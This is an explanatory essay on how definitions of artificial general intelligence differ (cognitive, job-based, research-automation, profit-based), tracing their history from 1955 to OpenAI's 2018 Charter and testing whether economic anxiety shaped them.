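# Public economic anxiety and the changing definition of AGI

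## What a definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence (AI) of roughly human or greater generality. Such a machine could do most of what people do with their minds, whereas a chess program can only play chess. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies have said that they intend to build AGI, but there is no agreed test for it. People have defined it by the range of a machine's mental abilities, by the paid work it could take over, by its ability to do scientific research and, in one contract, by the profit it earns. A machine could meet one of these definitions years before it met another. Public fear for jobs is one possible explanation for why the work-based definitions became so familiar, but the question remains open.

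OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra is a good example of how widely definitions of AGI differ. At its release briefing on September 3, 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era", as Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang then said that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

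Two people in Musser's article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published later that month, would disagree about whether Astra is AGI even if they agreed on all its test scores. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI to the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. By that standard, Astra and its 2023 predecessors all count as AGI. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness expects a truly intelligent system to learn and reason better than a person after reading far less, a standard Astra does not meet.

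Neither view is an operational definition, one that states which observation would show that a machine has reached AGI. Bach gives no figure for "far less", and Agüera y Arcas gives no list of requests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that a machine can pass a definition only if it is possible for a machine to fail it.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) give an operational definition in *A Definition of AGI*. They start from the informal statement that AGI matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use a standard psychological theory that divides human cognition into broad abilities such as reasoning and memory. They test the machine on ten abilities with the kind of tests psychologists give people, then combine the results into a score from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 percent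 is AGI.

Even here the rule for combining scores matters. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recomputes the score with different exponents *p* in a generalized mean, ((x₁ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p). With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls the weak abilities weigh more. A machine with nine perfect scores and one zero gets 90 percent from the ordinary average and 0 percent from the geometric mean, which is the limit as *p* approaches zero. (The finishing line itself stays put, since no such mean reaches 100 percent until every ability does. What changes is how close anyone can say we are.)

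A definition of AGI also has to specify what software a model can use. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same objection on the day of the release, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

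### What the definitions count

Cognitive definitions count mental breadth. The one from Hendrycks and colleagues belongs here, as does Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should be able to match. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, counts something narrower, the efficiency with which a system picks up skills it was not prepared for, so that a machine earns nothing for what it has memorized. (Psychologists were here long before. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks, with some surprise, that their field already has a definition of general intelligence and that the AGI debate has largely gone on without it.)

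Labor-substitution definitions of AGI are based on how much paid work a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, the evaluation group METR defines it as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take several months. A machine can meet such a definition without having a mind much like ours, and its ability to match us at things nobody pays for doesn't count toward meeting it. Aguilera Briones therefore objects that market effect is not a direct measure of cognition.

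Research-automation definitions count an AI as AGI when it can do science, especially AI research, without human help. Their appeal is that using AI to improve AI might make each further improvement easier, a process called recursive self-improvement. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) formalizes this kind of definition. It scores an agent in each family of abilities by its worst result on any set of tests in that family. To reach a level, the agent must clear a threshold in every family, and the level labeled "AGI" requires sustained, autonomous self-improvement. METR thinks systems short of AGI might automate much of AI research, in which case a research-automation definition would be met before METR's own.

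*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed on a test for AGI of at least $100 billion in profits. Profit is an odd test because a company could earn that much with a very narrow product.

Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the Astra release, associates OpenAI's definition of AGI with economic value, DeepMind's with a cognitive profile, Chollet's with learning efficiency and Anthropic's with faster research. It argues that these differences are why Astra's results on different tests seem to contradict one another.

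### The settings

Within any one kind of definition, whether a system counts as AGI still depends on details that a short statement of the definition tends to omit. Six of these affect the answer most.

| Setting | OpenAI's Charter | METR | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks | "most" valuable work, with no unit for counting it | the vast majority of non-physical work | ten cognitive abilities |
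| Which humans | "humans" | experts | a well-educated adult |
| Physical work | open | excluded | excluded |
| Cost | open | open | open |
| Autonomy | "highly autonomous", with no test | implied by months-long projects | not stated |
| Feasibility or adoption | open | feasibility, since METR treats adoption separately | does not arise |

The phrase "most economically valuable work" specifies little of this beyond restricting the tasks to work with a market value. "Most" could refer to tasks, jobs, hours or wages, and the choice can change whether a machine counts as AGI. In an economy with six manual workers earning $30,000 a year each and four desk workers earning $90,000 each, a machine that could do every desk job would cover two-thirds of the work by wages but two-fifths by headcount. The phrase also doesn't specify which economy or which year to use, and the year matters because people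 move into new jobs as machines take over their old ones.

The other five settings stay open. The rest of the Charter's sentence helps with two of them, though not much. It names humans as the comparison, without saying whether the machine must beat the median worker in an occupation or the best one. It also requires a high degree of autonomy, which turns out to depend on how much failure one will accept. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours on tasks where a success rate of 50 percent will do, and for about 70 minutes where the rate must be 80 percent. On physical work the Charter's definition is silent, so it is unclear whether a system that cannot lay a brick is still in the running. Cost is missing as well. (ARC Prize put the bill for Astra's 62.7 percent at $26,000. Expert surveys, by contrast, ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which must do every task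 more cheaply than a human worker as well as better.)

These problems can be fixed. Aguilera Briones mentions a threshold from forecasting work, which is met when it is feasible to automate more than 90 percent of the economic roles of 2025. That threshold specifies the share, the date and the last row of the table. OpenAI has not specified these for its own phrase. It also did not publish a result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks, which leaves open whether the model meets the company's own standard, as EconoTimes noted in an October 2026 article on the model's two puzzle scores.

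### Feasibility and adoption

The last of the six settings is whether a definition requires only that a machine could do a job (feasibility) or that people actually use it to do that job (adoption). This setting causes the most confusion in talk about jobs. If a program can draft contracts as well as a good lawyer, the lawyer still keeps the job when the program costs more to run than the lawyer's salary or the law requires a lawyer's signature. Only a feasibility definition would count that job as automated.

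*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) models the gap between what AI could do and what firms have a financial reason to use it for. In the model, as AI becomes more capable, it could in principle perform a larger share of tasks, and the cost of replacing a worker falls. Once that cost falls to the level of the wage, firms have a reason to adopt AI faster. The model assumes that only human labor creates new value, a contested claim from political economy, but the distinction between technical capability and affordability does not depend on that assumption. According to METR, whether AGI would cause mass unemployment also depends on regulation and the speed of technical progress. AGI defined by technical feasibility could therefore exist while employment figures looked normal.

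The separation is less clear in practice. Aguilera Briones points out that feasibility is hard to establish without deployment, because a job involves things that no test of it covers. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco run entirely by an AI, which fell behind on the rent, granted leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. A written exam in retail management would probably not have revealed these problems.

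### Who certifies and who profits

Aguilera Briones sorts definitions into five families by what they treat as the unit of achievement: task performance, economic substitution, position on a scale of levels, a profile of mental test scores, and efficiency at learning new skills. (A further position is to draw no line at all.) Aguilera Briones rates a representative of each family as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether it has a usable test, whether it requires breadth, whether it is explicit about autonomy, how precise its comparison group is, and whether it keeps its meaning over time. The Charter's definition is rated partial on all five. The mental-profile and skill-learning definitions each get three highs and two partials. The loose popular idea that AGI is whatever beats people at most cognitive tasks gets one partial and four lows.

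Aguilera Briones concedes that one person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring. No second rater has repeated the scoring, so the marks are best read as one careful reader's opinion. They measure how well each definition would serve to settle in public whether AGI has arrived, and Aguilera Briones accepts that someone who wanted an early warning would weigh the criteria differently. The scheme has no family for research automation and does not score contractual triggers.

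The audit that accompanies the scores requires less trust in the scorer because it mostly records institutional facts: who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can appeal it and who can revise the definition. OpenAI wrote the Charter's definition and stands to gain from either verdict, because claiming that AGI has arrived helps it raise money and denying it avoids regulatory and contractual consequences. Nobody is assigned to certify the verdict, there is no outside appeal, and OpenAI can revise the wording itself. The academics who run the expert surveys do not certify AGI and have only professional interests at stake.

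Aguilera Briones notes that a company's stake in whether AGI has been reached does not make its definition false. The stake is still a reason to examine what the company would lose by announcing AGI. Under earlier terms between OpenAI and Microsoft, a declaration of AGI would have changed both companies' rights. In September 2026, Brockman told reporters that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI was now a marketing term.

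### Value judgments

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that no definition of AGI could be neutral, whoever wrote it. They class intelligence with health and well-being as a "thick" concept: to call a behavior intelligent is to describe it and also to approve of it. Anyone who defines the word therefore has to decide which behaviors deserve the approval. They go looking for those decisions and find them everywhere. OpenAI's definition treats unpaid work as less valuable. Levels of AGI, a scale that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, leaves out physical tasks without explanation, although such tasks are no harder to test. (Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, once proposed that a machine should enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. One can at least tell whether there is coffee.)

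One could reply that a definition can be a mere convention. People can adopt a shared yardstick to compare systems without believing that it captures what intelligence really is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that choosing the yardstick still involves values. Levels of AGI is meant to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, and the best language for one of those purposes may not be the best for another.

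That answer seems right about choosing a definition, but it does not extend to applying one. Once someone has fixed the ten abilities and the educated adult as the standard, whether Astra scores 100 percent is a question of fact, and a critic who dislikes the standard should get the same number. Poverty lines also rest on value judgments, yet statisticians can still count the poor. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who urge researchers in their 2025 paper to drop AGI as their guiding goal, allow that better definitions might avoid some of the problems they list. The argument is still right on an important point, that we cannot determine which definition to use from facts about machines.

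### The hypothesis about economic anxiety

Something other than the machines' abilities must then determine which definition people use. One candidate is economic anxiety, the fear that people will lose jobs or income because of AI. The hypothesis is that rising economic anxiety shifted the working meaning of AGI from having a broad range of mental abilities toward being able to replace human workers.

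Work-based definitions of AGI appeared before AI had much economic effect, so fears of losing jobs to it can hardly have produced them. In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud described AI usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. OpenAI's Charter followed with its own work-based definition in 2018. It is still worth testing whether economic anxiety helped these definitions prevail over the alternatives.

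Even that version assumes a shift that needs evidence. Musser describes a different shift, in which people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence or consciousness. The detailed proposals from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Google DeepMind both define AGI in cognitive terms, and both date from 2025 or later, when the public was already worried about AI and jobs.

If the shift did happen, timing is the easiest thing to check. If public anxiety helped cause it, job fears should rise in the polls before the definitions change. The reverse order would suggest that the definitions helped cause the fear, with companies alarming the public by announcing machines that would do most work. Timing alone would not be enough, since many things about AI rose together in these years. There should also be documented evidence that public concern influenced the definitions, such as a drafter citing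 concern about employment, or a survey team adding a question about occupations because readers kept asking about their jobs.

Public anxiety is the better explanation only if its rivals fit the evidence less well, and the rivals make different predictions. If fundraising drove the change, work-based wording should be most common where companies address investors, regardless of poll results. If contracts drove it, the wording should change when the parties negotiate. Forecasters need questions that can eventually be resolved, and performance in an occupation is easier to check than qualities of mind, so they would favor work-based definitions even if nobody feared unemployment. If slow progress in robotics drove the change, definitions should narrow from all work to desk work, and METR's restriction to non-physical work fits this prediction.

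## Definitions before the large companies, 1955 to 2017

According to *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the term from jasmi.news, definitions of AGI have "inched toward the measurable, practical, and achievable" over half a century. It says they now emphasize how well AI does human jobs and give less weight than before to recursive self-improvement, inner agency and the ability to handle any new task.

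In the early texts, some writers imagined machines that learn and improve themselves, others imagined machines that do people's work, and a few imagined both within a page or two. The claim depends on which idea came first and whether anyone used either one to define general intelligence.

### Self-improvement

On August 31, 1955, four researchers proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 studying "artificial intelligence". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

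They listed seven topics, of which self-improvement was the fifth. It gets three sentences. A truly intelligent machine, they wrote, will "probably" carry out activities that deserve the name self-improvement, some schemes for this already exist, and the question seems open to abstract study. So they expected an intelligent machine to improve itself, but they did not make that the test of whether it was intelligent. (The word "job" turns up as well, in the first topic, where it means anything a machine does. Nobody's employment is at stake.)

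The statistician I. J. Good argued that self-improving machines would end the need for work six years before the paper that made the idea of machine self-improvement famous. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

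That paper was Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its best-known passage, which Bookmate carries in a book excerpt, has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
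4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "better machines" to "explosion". By definition, the machine is a better designer than people are, so if people managed to build it, it can presumably build something better still. That is one round of improvement, but an explosion needs many, with gains that don't fade. If the first redesign added 10 points to some measure of ability and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach 20 points, however many redesigns followed.

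J. S. Hall makes a related point about human-level AI. Even if people can eventually build an artificial mind equal to their own, and that mind can build another equal to itself, it does not follow that either of them can improve itself without limit. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) also analyzes how the limits of computation might restrict self-improvement.

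Good defined his machine by its superiority in every intellectual activity, then inferred that it would improve itself. His definition therefore does not depend on whether the explosion follows. In the terms used for AGI today, this is a cognitive definition, with a much higher standard than the well-educated adult chosen by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, came closer to putting self-improvement into the definition. He coined the term "seed AI", which LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines as an AGI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. It might start with minimal intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rounds, whereas Good's process could begin only after people had built something smarter than themselves.

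In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained why that might be possible by comparing AI with evolution. Evolution has no foresight, so our ancestors acquired a lot of complex, specialized machinery before general intelligence appeared, and it appeared too recently for the older machinery to adapt to it. Human designers can plan for general intelligence from the start, so they could build a complete but "imbecilic" mind and then use whatever intelligence it had as a tool for building more. He did not think this would be easy. He believed intelligence has no single essence, so even the primitive version would need the right set of subsystems working together.

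Even here, self-improvement defines only one kind of AGI, the seed AI. A system with broad abilities but no access to its own code would still be an AGI on LessWrong's definition. Yudkowsky's argument is about how to build general intelligence, and people who disagree about that can still agree on what general intelligence is.

### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put learning at the center of the definition and made it mathematical. They condensed informal definitions from psychologists and others into one, that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a definition that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies and chatbots, which ruled out any test built around human senses or language.

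Legg and Hutter use the setup of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, since that is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter argue that almost any game, puzzle or test fits this form. The agent doesn't need to understand instructions, because it can learn how it is doing from the reward, much as a dog learns from treats.

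The measure adds up the agent's performance over every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E

The agent, π, is formally a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. The formula does not depend on how the agent works inside, so π could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

Each μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The set E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, subject to a cap on rewards. Legg and Hutter leave out the rest because nobody could test an agent in them and most would have no structure for an agent to learn.

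V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. The cap keeps this total at 1 or below. Discounting future rewards at a fixed rate is more common, but any fixed rate limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan, and some tasks require planning further than that. For example, if each round counts for 95 percent of the one before, the agent plans about 20 rounds ahead. The cap avoids the need to pick a rate.

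K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity because usually no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment in the sum, and it halves with every additional bit of complexity. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that ordinary intelligence tests do the same. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but its fifth value, 58, would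 be marked wrong.

The weighting strongly affects which agents score well. A specialist that earns the maximum reward of 1 in one environment with a 20-bit description, and nothing anywhere else, scores 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth. A learner that earns just 0.1 in a single 5-bit environment scores over 3,000 times as much. This is why Legg and Hutter give IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low universal intelligence. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after which observations and usually repeats the best one.

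AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. It considers every environment it might be in, gives more credence to the simpler ones, updates on what it observes and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. AIXI learns, but it is a fixed rule for choosing actions and never has to rewrite itself. An agent could therefore get a perfect score without any self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense. This is a good reason to distinguish learning from self-improvement, which often appear together in histories of AGI.

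The formula is an exact definition, but nobody can use it to calculate the score of any interesting agent, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would rank. They suggested that humans might not do much better than some machine-learning algorithms, because our brains specialize in handling information from human senses. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a version that people could run, and acknowledged that turning the measure into a practical test is not straightforward. The formula also doesn't set a score that would count as AGI.

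The choice of weights is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the effort to relate intelligence to good decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Another problem is that K depends on the programming language used to write the shortest program. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a constant number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable language. But since the weight halves with each additional bit, a constant of only 20 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

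The formula gives no special credit for useful work. A realistic simulation of a law office would take a very long program to describe, so even the ability to replace every lawyer in the world would add almost nothing to a machine's score.

### Work

The idea of measuring machines by people's work is at least as old as the Dartmouth proposal. *agi (disambiguation)* recounts that in 1947 Alan Turing spoke of machines that could do any job a "human computer" could do, in one ten-thousandth of the time. A computer was then a person who did calculations for a living. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. The forecast was wrong, but it contains most of a labor-substitution definition. It compares machines with a man, covers any work, and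 concerns what machines can do rather than whether they are adopted.

The first recorded use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war written at the University of Maryland for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud required an AGI to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, to be able to acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge, and to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. It did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

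Gubrud included the clause about operations because he feared that AI could remove the human limits on war. People limit how fast a country can arm itself because they get tired, make mistakes and go home at night, and they resist "being herded into senseless wars". If AI replaced them in mines, factories, cockpits and planning rooms, a government could order its war machine into action without delay or resistance. An AI that had a broad mind but couldn't run a factory would not create this danger, so a purely cognitive definition would not have captured his concern.

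Gubrud also worried about jobs. *Nanotechnology and International Security* predicts that molecular manufacturing, and still more advanced AI, will end wage labor as an organizing principle of the world economy. City dwellers would be stranded without work, and their insecurity might bring demagogues to power. The paper then considers the possibility that human-level AI systems will take part in their own improvement and produce "an explosion of intelligence". The earliest known discussion of AGI under that name therefore combines mental breadth, labor substitution, fear of unemployment and recursive self-improvement. The job fears are one author's predictions, though, and the wording of the definition comes from the paper's military argument.

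Nils Nilsson went furthest in using work to measure AI. In 2005 he proposed replacing the Turing test, which a machine passes by convincing people that it is human, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. The Foresight Institute reprints the passage along with 22 sample jobs that Nilsson took from an American employment database, including computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, geographer, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that AI would never automate all of those jobs, and he answered that "humans do all of those things."

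Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, put the full list at more than 1,500 jobs. He measured progress by the fraction of jobs machines could do, so 300 out of 1,500 would score 20 percent. This method gives the jobs of geographer and retail salesperson equal weight, although far more people work in retail sales. The score is therefore a better measure of the variety of work machines can do than of their share of the economy. That makes it closer to a cognitive definition than it first appears, and different from the OpenAI Charter's later phrase "economically valuable work", which adds a criterion of economic value.

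Nilsson also distinguished feasibility from adoption. He first wrote that programs must be able to perform the jobs. Later in the same paper, he proposed testing only whether we have the capability to automate them, not whether anyone actually does. Part of his reason was that many existing jobs would disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

Nilsson argued for general-purpose, "educable" systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. He opposed special-purpose systems, although writing 1,500 separate programs, one for the paralegal, another for the dishwasher and so on, could also raise his fraction. An educable system would start with a minimal, though still extensive, set of built-in abilities, which would have to include the ability to improve through learning. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012)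 quotes his argument at length.

His 2008 lecture slides suggest why. They quote Turing on the universal computer, which can be programmed for different jobs, so engineers don't have to build a new machine for each one. With an educable system, teaching would also replace much of the programming. In the slides, Nilsson listed skills that separate AI programs already had, such as playing games, proving theorems and recognizing speech, and asked whether some combination of them would amount to human-level AI. He left the question open. His fraction cannot settle it, because the score is the same whether one system learns all the jobs or a thousand specialized systems do one each. The requirement for a single teachable system is a separate condition, and it brings open-ended learning back into a definition that seems to be entirely about employment.

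### The second coining of the term

Gubrud's phrase did not influence the people who made it popular. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would be too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but found it better than the alternatives. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, when someone pointed it out.

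Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, a chapter for the same book, shows a trace of the change. Its heading gives the book's forthcoming title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, which includes both names.

Goertzel avoided the term "strong AI" because John Searle had already used it in philosophy to label the view that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed to him needlessly rude to the people who had built Deep Blue. "General" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists think IQ tests measure. He admitted that the word was not quite right, because no real system could ever be totally general.

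The definition that came with the new name does not mention jobs. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) loosely describe AGI as AI that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created. They contrast it with "narrow AI" for specific tasks such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases and driving cars. They also consider "human-level intelligence" but decide against it because humans are much better at some things than at others, which makes it hard to say what the human level would be for a machine built along quite different lines.

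Gubrud's earlier definition of AGI already included work. If the history starts with this book, a natural starting point because it launched the name, then AGI began as an idea about autonomy and learning, and jobs were added later.

### From descriptions to tests

Within a few years, the AGI community's own documents began to mention jobs. In October 2009 a group of researchers, including Goertzel and Joscha Bach, met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to draw up a roadmap to AGI. Adams and colleagues describe the final goal as a system that can match and possibly exceed humans in the full breadth of their intellectual abilities. As an interim goal that people could agree on, they took Nilsson's idea of automating most of the tasks that humans perform for pay.

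They settled on a "pragmatic, high-level goal" as the best they could agree upon, because general intelligence in humans is so varied that a comprehensive, fine-grained way to measure it in machines seemed practically impossible. They also kept strong requirements about learning. A system must take on new tasks without reprogramming, and it must make any changes to its structure over time by itself. IBM's Watson, which had just beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, did not qualify, because moving it to insurance or call-center work would have taken significant reprogramming.

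Luke Muehlhauser made a similar choice in 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the new name of the institute where Yudkowsky had written about self-improvement. His *What is AGI?* answers critics who said AGI was too ill-defined to discuss usefully. Muehlhauser begins with the idea behind the term, which he takes to be the capacity to pursue goals efficiently across many domains and to transfer learning from one domain to another. He imagines a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs that is superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. It would not count as general because it could not cope with an arbitrary new problem.

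He then gives four operational tests, in what he takes to be increasing order of difficulty. The first is a version of the Turing test that carried a $100,000 prize, in which a program must convince half the judges that it is human during 30 minutes of free conversation while also interpreting sound and images. The second is Wozniak's coffee-making task, which Goertzel and others turned into a test. The third is Goertzel's robot college student test, in which a robot must enroll at a university, attend classes as humans do and earn a degree. The fourth is the employment test.

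None of the four requires a machine to improve itself. The college test comes closest to testing open-ended learning, since the robot has to acquire its knowledge on the spot. Muehlhauser leaned toward Nilsson's test. He suggested a standard list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial truck license. He admitted this was a little unfair, because probably no single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and a true AGI could presumably train itself much faster. The exams would test the machine's job skills rather than its ability to learn them.

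His historical examples support using a long list. Leading researchers once considered chess the height of intellect, and as late as 1976 Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of machine ultraintelligence. Computers then overtook the best human players, yet in 2013 AGI still seemed decades away. Google's driverless car might also have looked like AGI to a researcher in the 1960s, who would not have guessed that the company would map almost every road in advance. A trick like this may work for any single task, but it is harder to imagine one that works for paralegals, dishwashers and marriage counselors alike.

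### How much of the story survives

Turing was discussing human work by 1947 and Simon by 1965, and the first known definition of AGI contains a clause about it. Hardly anyone had used self-improvement as the defining criterion. Good treated it as a consequence of intelligence, the Dartmouth group as a probable symptom, and Yudkowsky as a way to achieve it. The claim that definitions moved from self-improvement to labor is therefore wrong about their origins.

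A smaller version of the story does survive. Between 2007 and 2013, some of the people who had adopted the name AGI went from describing a mind to proposing a test, and when they wanted a test they reached for jobs. Other forecasters were doing much the same. *agi (disambiguation)* notes that Nick Bostrom's survey of experts asked about AI that could carry out most human professions, and that Holden Karnofsky preferred to speak of "transformative AI", defined by an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Cognitive definitions did not disappear. Adams and colleagues kept theirs as the destination. (A few well-remembered texts also cannot show how most researchers used the words, which would take a count across many papers.)

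These writers gave reasons related to measurement. Muehlhauser was answering the charge of vagueness, and the roadmap group needed a way to compare results. Neither cited public concern about employment. Commercial pressure already existed, but at least one observer, McCarthy, thought it was moving definitions away from human-level AI. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he complained that slow progress and the demand to exploit existing results had led many people to "mistakenly redefine AI". Some of the new definitions left humans to do parts of the task that a human-level program would have to do itself. A field that redefines its goal this way ends up building systems that assist workers, whereas Nilsson's test calls for systems that replace them.

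Nilsson is the best candidate for someone whose definition grew out of economic anxiety, because he wrote about AI and unemployment for decades, but he associated human-level AI with the automation of work while he was still looking forward to that automation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), he acknowledged that some people feared automation and the loss of jobs, but he called the fear paradoxical and argued that we ought to greet the end of toil enthusiastically, since most of us would rather be doing something else. In a later essay, *The Future of Work*, he predicted lasting unemployment, especially among people without much education, and doubted that new jobs would make up for it, because machines would be able to do many of those too.

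## Company charters, plans and public statements, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nilsson and Muehlhauser had already argued for measuring AI by jobs. OpenAI's definition was stricter than Nilsson's standard, which required only that machines do a job acceptably.

The Charter is still on OpenAI's website. In the eight years since OpenAI published it, the company's leaders have also described AGI as AI that is smarter than humans, a gradual transition, a product for everyone on Earth and a "spiritual concept".

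### The Charter and its wording

One of the Charter's promises depends on its definition of AGI. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying this requires a forecast of when machines will meet the Charter's definition, which is so loose that two forecasters could agree about the technology and still disagree about whether the promise applied.

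OpenAI also wrote that AI would have a broad impact on society before AGI. It evidently thought of AGI as a later and larger development than AI starting to affect people's lives.

OpenAI gave no reason for defining AGI in terms of economic value. If fear for jobs played a part, there may be evidence in the testimony that its strategy and communications director gave to a House subcommittee that same month, with the new Charter attached. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) called the effect of AI on the workforce the "one trillion dollar question" and cited widely differing forecasts. The World Economic Forum thought AI might destroy 7 million jobs worldwide by 2020 and create 2 million. Gartner, a research firm, expected 1.8 million losses and 2.3 million gains. McKinsey, a consultancy, estimated losses of 400 million to 800 million by 2030. Clark asked the government to spend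 more on retraining, and warned that people in regions where automated jobs were not replaced might lose faith in their politicians and turn to extremism.

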